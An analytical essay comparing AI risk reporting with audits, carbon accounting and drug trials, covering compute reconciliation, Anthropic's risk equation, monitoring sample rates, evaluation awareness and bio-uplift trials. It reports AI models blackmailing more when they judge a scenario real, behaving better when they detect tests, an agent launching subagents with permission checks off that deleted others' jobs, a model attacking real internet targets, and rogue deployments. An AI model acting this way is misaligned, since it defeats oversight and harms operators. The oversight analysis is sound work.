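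Wirecard's books balanced throughout the fraud. The *Financial Times* later reported that for three years EY had not obtained confirmation directly from the Singapore bank where much of the cash was then supposed to be, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. The fraud lasted as long as the auditors accepted these in place of the bank's own records. Outside confirmation required a figure in the accounts that a bank could confirm or deny and a bank with no reason to lie about it, and both existed in this case.

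### Fuel, carbon and the common unit

Climate disclosure has a weaker version of the same protection. A haulage company calculates its carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the fuel it burned by an emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide each unit of fuel gives off. Diesel gives off about 2.7 kilograms per litre, so a company that burns a million litres reports about 2,700 tonnes.

Both numbers in this multiplication are hard to fudge. The litres of diesel appear on invoices, and the fuel supplier has copies. The emission factor follows from chemistry, since burning conserves carbon atoms and nearly all the carbon in diesel becomes carbon dioxide. An auditor who has checked the fuel bill therefore has little left to check in the emissions figure.

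Companies first convert other greenhouse gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide, but most of it breaks down within a couple of decades, so scientists compare the warming that each gas causes over a fixed period. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put a tonne of methane from fossil fuels at about 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or more than 80 over 20 years. Companies normally use 100 years, so a gas producer that leaks 100 tonnes of methane reports about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The 100-year period is a convention, and companies' figures are comparable because they agreed to use it.

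The method is less reliable for emissions that can't be calculated from fuel bills. Methane leaks don't appear on any invoice, so the Environmental Protection Agency long estimated them by counting pieces of equipment and multiplying by an average leak. Ramón Alvarez and colleagues (2018) measured methane at American oil and gas sites and put the industry's emissions about 60% above the agency's estimate. They thought the likely reason was that the averages missed leaks during abnormal conditions, such as equipment failures.

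Figures for supply-chain emissions, or scope 3, are weaker still. A company often doesn't know how much fuel its suppliers burned, so it multiplies the money it spent by an industry average. If it spends $1 million on steel parts and the average is 0.8 kilograms per dollar, the estimate is 800 tonnes. If it then moves to a cleaner supplier that charges 10% more, the estimate rises to 880 tonnes, although actual emissions have fallen. In principle the company could use the supplier's own scope 1 figure instead, because a customer's scope 3 emissions are someone else's scope 1, but many suppliers don't provide one.

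### When raters have no agreed measure

Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records have no common measure, so their scores often differ. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters and found that the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which concern whether a company will repay its debts, correlated at 0.92.

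Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' hundreds of indicators into common categories to find out why the raters disagreed. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measuring the same topic in different ways, 38% to covering different topics, and 6% to giving the same categories different weights. Readers could undo the last part by choosing their own weights. As an example of different measurement, one rater might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of labour cases it faces in court. Raters who scored a company well in one category also tended to score it well in others, so their overall impression of the company may have influenced their scores in each category.

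Credit raters agree partly because they start from the same audited accounts and partly because they are all trying to predict whether a borrower will default. They can agree and still be wrong, as they were when they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. But defaults eventually showed that those ratings were wrong, whereas no later event shows whether a company's ESG score was correct.

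A frontier developer's rating of its own catastrophic risk is more like an ESG score than a credit rating. Each developer chooses which dangers to cover, which tests to measure them with and what "low" means. Since everyone hopes the catastrophe will never happen, there will be few outcomes to correct the ratings against. If two developers report low risk, a reader can't tell whether their models are equally safe or their scales differ.

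### Anthropic's risk equation

Anthropic has gone further than most in making its judgment explicit. Its second periodic risk report, published in August 2026, includes a long section on misalignment, meaning cases where a model pursues something that a reasonable person who understood the situation would object to. According to Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the section defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from such behavior that safeguards fail to prevent.

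For the risks it covers, Anthropic splits this total into three parts. Known misalignment is the kind the company has reason to think exists. Pervasive misalignment is unknown so far but would show itself across a wide range of inputs, so testing ought to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment is also unknown, and appears only in circumstances narrow enough that testing could miss it. Anthropic then factors each part into three numbers:

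risk = (probability that the misalignment occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organized around claims that follow the same split. It claims separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from the severe context-dependent kind is low. Other claims state that safeguards would probably limit the damage. Two more cover what the split leaves out: dangers outside the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, and deliberately engineered misalignment.

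Thezvi accepts that the split and the factoring are both true as accounting identities, but doubts that anyone can use them because nobody can measure the terms. The doubt is justified, because the equation holds equally well for very different estimates. Suppose the harm would be $10 trillion, its probability is 0.01 and safeguards would fail to prevent 0.05 of it. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.05 × $10 trillion, or $5 billion. If the probability is instead 0.1 and the unprevented share is 0.5, the expected harm is $500 billion, a hundred times as much, and the equation still holds. The manager who invented a sale had to create a receivable and then explain it. An analyst who replaced the second set of numbers with the first would not have to change any other entry in the company's records, because the total is only the product of the three factors.

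A hundredfold error is also plausible, because the two factors are likely to be wrong together. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without the company's monitoring detecting it. If that claim is false, hidden misalignment is more probable and the safeguards are less likely to stop it. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would then fail too. He also disputes the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, arguing that if misalignment were that widespread and still undetected, the company probably hadn't been containing it.

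The equation also did not decide the final rating. Anthropic gave the equation's terms verbal ratings such as "low" and "very unlikely", and concluded that its arguments probably supported an overall rating of "very low". It then rated the risk "low" instead, mainly because Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real targets on the internet during a British government test, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This caution was sensible, but it means the overall rating differs from what its parts imply, which in company accounts would be an error to correct.

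The equation is still useful as an outline of the argument. It lets a critic say exactly which claim they reject, as thezvi does at length, and makes it harder for a developer to skip an awkward category. An outside reviewer can also check whether the conclusion follows from the claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They say that their review was "relatively lightweight" and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Unlike an auditor, who can write to third parties to confirm a company's books, they had no outside source to check the report against.

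More access helps reviewers assess a risk estimate, but it doesn't let them verify it as they could a bank balance. METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data when it reviewed a different section, on the risk from AI systems that do AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted from a companion assessment had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Accountants who disagree about a bank balance can ask the bank, but METR and Anthropic had no comparable source to settle their disagreement.

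### Computing time bought and computing time logged

Some of the facts behind a risk estimate are plain counts, though, and these can reconcile. The best candidate is computing time. Training or running a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. The cloud company bills for each hour the chips are reserved. Inside the developer, scheduling software records which job used which chips and for how long. Over any quarter, then:

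chip-hours billed = training + experiments + tests + serving customers + internal use + idle time + unexplained

The unexplained remainder matters because it could contain a training run that the safety staff never heard about, or a copy of a model that someone, or the model itself, had set running outside the normal systems. Anthropic includes a persistent rogue deployment of this sort in its list of eight routes to catastrophe, and in its report it has to argue from indirect evidence that it would notice one.

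How much computing a developer can leave unaccounted for depends on what we want to rule out. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, which comes to 216 million chip-hours, and each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. A training run at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours, or 13% of the total. A developer that could account for 99% of its hours would have shown that the rest was too little for such a run. But a single rogue copy of a large model running on 72 chips for the whole quarter would use only 0.07% of the hours, so about fourteen of them could fit in the unaccounted 1%.

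A developer's cloud bill serves as an outside check on its own records, like the bank's letter in the Wirecard case, because the cloud company wants payment for every hour and has no reason to leave any out. The check is weaker for Google, which trains its models in its own data centers, so most of the second record would come from another department of the same company. The comparison can also expose only missing entries. If a developer logged a dangerous experiment as routine customer service, its books would still add up, much as Wirecard's did.

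### Test runs started and test runs reported

A developer can test a model for a dangerous ability many times, with different instructions and tools, and report only some of the results. Suppose the testing software recorded 40 runs and the system card describes 10. If 12 of the others crashed and 18 used an outdated setup, the numbers add up to 40, and a reader will want to know what the 18 showed. Without the total, the reader wouldn't know to ask. A total like this would expose both selective reporting and accidental omissions by a company that believes it has looked at everything.

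Ordinary losses have already happened, but a company can still miss some when it counts them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for break-ins of the kind it later described in its prospectus. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the real internet and found six affected runs, which made up three incidents, according to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set of them. Anthropic's staff came across the missing set in August while assembling files to send to METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

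Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is decent evidence that the list is now complete, because the second search covered far more transcripts. But comparing counts might have exposed the problem in July. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, Irregular. If Irregular or the software that launched the tests kept a count of runs, Anthropic could have compared that count with the number of transcripts it had searched and seen a shortfall.

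### Activity produced and activity monitored

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* comes closest to a usable total in its account of monitoring. After a model has done some work inside the company, other models read a sample of it for signs of misbehavior. They read all of the extended reasoning that models write in the company's common agent software, and 25% of the significant actions that coding agents take there. They read 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of everything else, with some inconsistency. After further filtering, about 50 cases a week reach human researchers.

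These rates limit one term of the risk equation, which the equation can't do on its own. Suppose the monitors read half of a model's activity, a single harmful action is equally likely to fall anywhere in it, and only monitoring could stop the harm. Then safeguards will miss at least half of such actions, so an analyst can't set the unprevented share at 0.05. Controls that block an action before it happens would lower the share, but the developer would have to identify them.

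If monitors had a 0.2% chance of reading any one action, a model would have to take about 350 harmful actions before they were as likely as not to have read at least one. Anthropic's case for its safeguards relies on a version of this arithmetic. As thezvi summarizes it, a model would have to think about sabotage so often before succeeding that monitors would catch it at least once. The argument is reasonable if there are many attempts and the model can't tell which traffic the monitors sample, but a log doesn't show whether either condition holds.

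A percentage also needs a complete denominator. In the blog post, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs belonging to other people. The company found out from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no record. Sampling a higher share of the logged traffic wouldn't have helped. To detect the missing conversations, Anthropic would have had to compare the text its servers generated with the text in its logs.

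The same comparison would have exposed a larger gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated Claude's answers. The setting that turned the filters off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so anyone counting alerts would have seen none and might have felt reassured. Comparing the number of exchanges served with the number the filters checked would have shown a difference that eventually reached about 133 million.

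Afterwards Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review the exchanges, and gave results that do add up. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model flagged 1,197 exchanges, 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 440 from elsewhere. All but 62 of the 440 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly worrying misuse. A reader can check the subtraction and see which exchanges a person looked at. But a reader can't tell from these figures whether 1,197 is the right starting number, because that depends on how many transcripts the company had kept and how well Claude Sonnet 5 could recognize a dangerous one.

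### Who checks the totals

No frontier developer appears to publish a statement that reconciles its computing time, test runs or monitored activity, and no auditor signs one. The law requires little of this. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments but not the counts behind them. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document how much computation they used to train a model and to provide the figure to the AI Office on request, but a figure for one model can't reveal a second model that the developer left out.

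Outside evaluators have examined some of what AI developers do internally. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. That tested how well the monitors work on the activity they cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk that some might operate outside the companies' control. After its autumn investigation at Anthropic, METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's faster progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could hardly say this without seeing some figures for compute over time, so developers can evidently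 show them to an outsider.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a much stricter check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would have to show inspectors a training record that reproduced the snapshots. Governments would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could train a model on unregistered ones. Shavit meant the plan for governments that don't trust each other, and it would need changes to the chips' software and a good deal of cooperation from chipmakers.

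Anthropic could start with something more modest, since a listed company must give investors audited accounts. Its auditors must already check that it owed what it says it paid for computing, and they can ask the cloud companies to confirm the charges for rented chips. The cloud companies' records also show how many chip-hours the money bought. No law yet requires the auditors or anyone else to match those hours to named jobs.

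## Randomized trials and the testing of AI models

An auditor who matched every chip-hour to a named job could confirm that a developer had run its tests, but not that the tests could have found the danger. To deal with this problem, U.S. drug regulators usually require a company to show that a new drug works in randomized trials, which assign patients to groups by chance, before selling it. People who call for an "FDA for AI" hope that a regulator could get equally good evidence about a frontier model.

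### What each part of a drug trial does

In 1947 Britain had too little streptomycin, a new antibiotic, to treat everyone with tuberculosis. The Medical Research Council treated 55 patients with streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 others with bed rest alone. Within six months, 4 of the patients on streptomycin and 14 of the others had died.

X-rays showed that 17 of the 52 control patients improved without streptomycin, so doctors who had watched only the treated patients would have credited the drug with some improvements that would have happened anyway.

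The council used random numbers in sealed envelopes to decide who got the drug. If doctors had chosen, they might have picked the patients they thought most likely to recover, and nobody could have separated the drug's effect from the effect of that choice. Random assignment also tends to balance the groups on things nobody measured, and it lets statisticians calculate how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. In this trial, chance alone would do so less than once in a hundred times.

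The patients knew whether they were getting injections, but the specialists who read the X-rays were blinded, meaning they did not know which group each film came from. Many later trials also blind the patients by giving the control group a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same, because people who expect to feel better often report that they do.

A trial also needs an endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the treatment worked, and researchers have to choose it before they see the results. Suppose they measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so researchers who chose the endpoint afterwards could usually find one that made the drug seem to work.

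A well-run trial can show that the treatment changed the endpoint, but not that the endpoint was worth measuring. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries save doctors time. Such a trial wouldn't show that the summaries kept the clinical meaning or that later care was safe.

### Carpenter and Ezell's six conditions

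In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what drug regulation depends on besides good experiments. They call the FDA's method approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a company test a product before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. These two powers reinforce each other. Companies follow the testing rules because they need the regulator's permission, and a company with more drugs in development wants to stay on good terms with it. SB 53 does not give California the power to block the sale of an AI model.

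They list six conditions that help this system work for drugs:

1. Regulators can identify the product, which is usually a molecule.
2. They can identify the companies, partly because developing a drug is expensive and companies claim patents on it.
3. Scientists can measure the risks. They know to look for liver damage, for example, and can estimate its probability from a large number of patients.
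4. The regulator knows when a company is running a trial, and sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company does.
5. Companies find it hard to develop and sell a new medicine secretly, partly because insurers want to see a licensed provider and a listed product before they pay.
6. The industry has few enough companies to watch, and doctors and other professionals enforce standards of their own.

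Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition about companies. Carpenter and Ezell thought most developers of the underlying models were well known, and rising training costs might keep their number small. But cheaper methods could allow many smaller developers to enter, and the businesses that build products on a model may know too little about it to test it properly. The product is harder to define, because people can alter a model's abilities after release.

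Secret development is a more serious problem for AI than for drugs. A failed drug can go unused without hurting anyone, but someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer asked for approval. Cloud companies might notice a very large training run, but a developer could move to a country with weaker rules.

Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition that risk can be measured. Experts can describe some harms but have no basis for assigning them probabilities, and there may be other harms that nobody has thought of. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because their designers had not imagined one.

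No one watches AI developers as closely as regulators watch banks. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Even the drug system has gaps. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 post-approval studies they had promised.

They warn against treating any of this as an "impossibility result", because regulation itself created some of the conditions. Drugs under study in the United States must have Investigational New Drug status, which is partly why regulators know about the trials. Regulated companies also set up departments to deal with the regulator, whose paperwork makes the companies easier to observe. The US drug law of 1906 let the government act against bad drugs only after they were on sale. The US began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug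 works in 1962.

The historical argument is convincing for the conditions about companies and testing, since a law could require AI developers to announce their tests, as drug law did for drug companies. It is less convincing for measuring risk, because no law can provide a large sample of catastrophes to measure it from. Carpenter and Ezell call the lack of large samples and well-defined risks perhaps the most important obstacle. They also worry that the worst harms could happen while regulators are still learning.

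Cato Institute commentators, who oppose licensing, also used the FDA comparison in 2026, arguing that the United States had drifted into an FDA for AI without the FDA's rules. After the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, the company shut them down and needed private talks with the government to get the controls lifted. The commentators complained that no public standard defined what would make a model safe enough to release. In a drug trial, by contrast, the company and the regulator can agree on an endpoint beforehand.

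### Scores without a control group

Most tests for dangerous capabilities give a model questions or tasks and count its successes. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That score is worrying, but it doesn't show how much better a person would do with o3 than with a search engine. Measuring this difference, called uplift, requires a comparison group of people without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes benchmarks, which grade a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, from trials that randomly give people access to AI.

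Tests of AI models don't always need randomization. Clinical trials randomize patients because patients differ from one another and sometimes recover without treatment. Testers can run the same model from the same starting point a thousand times, with and without a safeguard, and compare the results directly. For questions about the model alone, this may be a better experiment than most drug trials, but it can't show what people will manage to do with the model.

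An ethical test also cannot include a successful attack, the outcome of most concern in safety reports, so testers have to use a substitute, such as the quality of a written plan. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine, too, most new drugs are approved on the basis of substitutes, such as tumour shrinkage. Some substitutes turn out to be badly misleading. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that these heartbeats led to sudden death. When a randomized trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Researchers could discover the mistake because they could count deaths, but nobody can check in the same way whether people who write better attack plans would be better at carrying them out.

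A low score may also mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability. Doing so is called elicitation, and it includes writing better instructions, supplying tools and allowing more attempts. Weak elicitation is like too low a dose in a drug trial. A company that tests a painkiller at a tenth of the useful dose and finds no effect has learned little about the painkiller. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and it may be far below the model's true ability if the testers made little effort. A drug company has a reason to find the effective dose, because it wants to sell the drug, but an AI developer testing for a dangerous ability would usually prefer to find nothing.

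### The patient who knows which group he is in

Blinding works in drug trials because a dummy pill can look like the real one. The equivalent in testing an AI model's behavior is a test that looks like ordinary use, and models are getting good at telling the two apart. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

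A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. In June 2025 Anthropic published a longer study of blackmail, using a scenario much like the one in the Claude Opus 4 system card but with a company executive as the target instead of an engineer. In one version, the researchers told Claude to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test.

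Unlike the patients in the streptomycin trial, the runs behind these figures were not assigned to one group or the other, so something else, such as how carefully the model reasoned, could have affected both its belief and its behavior. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research addressed this problem by altering the models' written reasoning. The models covertly broke rules less often when their altered reasoning showed awareness of a test and more often when it did not. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

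In January 2026, Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misbehavior. But the model said it was being tested so often that the reviewers doubted they could learn much without substantial further experiments, so Apollo stopped the review. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card.

Patients who know which group they are in can bias a trial in either direction, depending on what they hope or fear. A model that detects it is being tested is more likely to bias the result in a reassuring direction, because developers train models to behave well and then test whether they do. Good behavior in a recognizable test is therefore weak evidence about behavior in ordinary use, though the model may behave well there too.

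### What 300 clean runs rule out

Suppose that a developer has solved all these problems, runs a realistic test 300 times, and never sees the model do anything dangerous. The true rate of dangerous behavior could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, we solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

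Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/300, or 1%. Doctors use the same shortcut, called the rule of three, for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

A rate of dangerous behavior just under 1% would be far too high for a popular product. Even if a model handling 10 million conversations a day did something dangerous in only 1 of every 100,000, there would be 100 dangerous conversations a day, and a 300-run test would miss the problem 99.7% of the time. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. A developer needs about 3 million clean runs to exclude a rate of one in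 a million.

The bound also depends on generous assumptions, including that the runs are independent and that the testers notice every failure. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model's behavior depends almost entirely on the scenario, the developer effectively has about 30 independent runs and can exclude only failure rates above about 10%. If the testers notice only half the failures, the bound doubles to 2%.

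The most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble real use, because an attacker doesn't ask questions at random. Suppose the model gives dangerous help for 0.5% of the ways of phrasing a request, a rate that 300 runs without a failure can't rule out. An attacker who tries 1,000 different phrasings has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it.

Drug trials have the same difficulty ruling out rare harms. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure excludes only rates above 1 in 1,000. Regulators accept this because a rare side effect usually harms patients one at a time, and they can restrict or withdraw the drug when reports come in. The worst AI harms, however, might be catastrophic the first time they occur.

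### Novices in a laboratory

Some tests of AI models are randomized trials, though most are not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known one on biological risk. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a full laboratory and safety training, but no instructions.

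An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their samples did not. The researchers publicly recorded their main endpoint, completion of the three central tasks, before the work began.

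Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) reached the endpoint, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because the work was harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

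Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. People with AI got further in most tasks and succeeded at one about six days sooner. This is decent evidence that AI helped modestly, but it is weaker than a positive result on the main endpoint would have been.

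The trial did resolve some disagreements. In a survey, experts and skilled forecasters had on average predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. After they saw the results and each other's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial also showed how rarely novices succeed without AI, a baseline that later studies need.

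The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. One of its authors, writing for METR, noted that four new frontier models came out while the study was running. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The advice has since become more accurate, and a 2026 model recommended the right materials and method where a mid-2025 model had got both wrong. Bad advice therefore held the novices back as well as a lack of hands-on skill, and newer models may already have removed part of the obstacle. Nobody will know how much until someone repeats the trial, because people can still fail with good advice.

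The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. All of them had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), compared novices with and without AI on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge.

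### When finding nothing is good news for the company

A drug company that runs a small, sloppy trial of a new medicine usually fails to prove that the medicine works, and so can't sell it. In an uplift trial, which tests whether an AI model helps people do something dangerous, the developer hopes to find no effect, and a small or careless trial is more likely to find none. Requiring developers to run randomized trials without setting standards for their size and quality could therefore produce reassuring results that provide little evidence of safety.

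In 2008 the FDA became concerned that new diabetes drugs might cause heart attacks. A trial too small to detect extra heart attacks would have made a harmful drug look safe, so the FDA told companies to show before approval that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. A company could pass only by running a trial large enough to narrow the interval.

AI developers could do the same by stating the largest uplift they would accept and reporting whether the upper end of the interval falls below it. If the limit were a doubling, the Hong trial would have failed this test, even though it found no significant uplift.

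Amazon's approach guards mainly against the opposite mistake, overstating uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 527 people without expert training planned fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased model, some used only the internet, and others wrote plans using the internet and then revised them with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted the uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

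Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the new version no longer met the standard when the researchers retested it. This was a good use of a threshold fixed in advance. But each extra condition an effect must meet before it counts reduces the chance of a false alarm by raising the chance of false reassurance, which is surely worse for weapons. The study also falls short of a full randomized trial. Gupta and colleagues balanced the groups by experience with AI but do not say they assigned people at random, and nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about what would have worked.

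*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a ten-person pilot, recommends measuring success at several points rather than relying on a single yes-or-no result. It also recommends recording how people use the AI, including where it misleads them. The pilot's volunteers lost time because the AI invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which a count of successes would have hidden. This advice is sound as long as researchers still choose one main endpoint beforehand. Otherwise a developer, like a drug company, could pick whichever measurement looked best.

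Keeping a control group from using AI is also getting harder. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists secret AI use by control participants, and models that change partway through, among the threats to these trials. In the Hong trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to some AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants' hopes can also affect results, because they know when they are using an AI model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomized study in which people reproduced the computations in published papers faster with an AI agent than without one, but all five participants were also authors of the study.

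Researchers who lack a control group without AI can compare two models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a piece of AI training code, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison measures the improvement from one model to the next well, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Several modest improvements could therefore add up to a large danger that no single comparison reveals.

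Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for a frontier developer, but it took four people more than a year, and a developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. He also wants trials of whether AI helps teams of experts, though experts are harder to recruit and their success at new research is harder to score. The twice-yearly schedule works only if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial finds more risk than expected, and it can't do that once it has published the model for anyone to download.

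## Registering tests in advance and reporting them by checklist

Most tests of frontier models will never be randomized trials, but two practices from clinical research could apply to almost any test. Registration means putting a test and its planned outcome measures on record before anyone knows the results. A reporting checklist lists what a report of the test must contain. Reformers have proposed both for AI and have so far made more progress with checklists.

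### What a trial registry records

A trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov names its main, or primary, outcome and any secondary ones. Registration guards against two abuses. If a sponsor withholds the results of a trial that went badly, as GlaxoSmithKline allegedly did with paroxetine, the entry still shows that the trial existed, and anyone can ask what happened. If researchers switch to whichever outcome looked best, readers can find the change by comparing the published paper with the entry. This works only if researchers register before seeing their data, since otherwise they can register the outcome that succeeded.

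Medical journals did much to spread advance registration. Under a policy that an international committee of editors adopted in 2005, member journals would publish a new trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling anyone. Registration then became the norm, according to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016), but many researchers still registered late or not at all. Of the 133 trials in the paper's sample that started after the policy took effect, 69 were registered on time and 22 were not registered at all.

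### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence that registration changes results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

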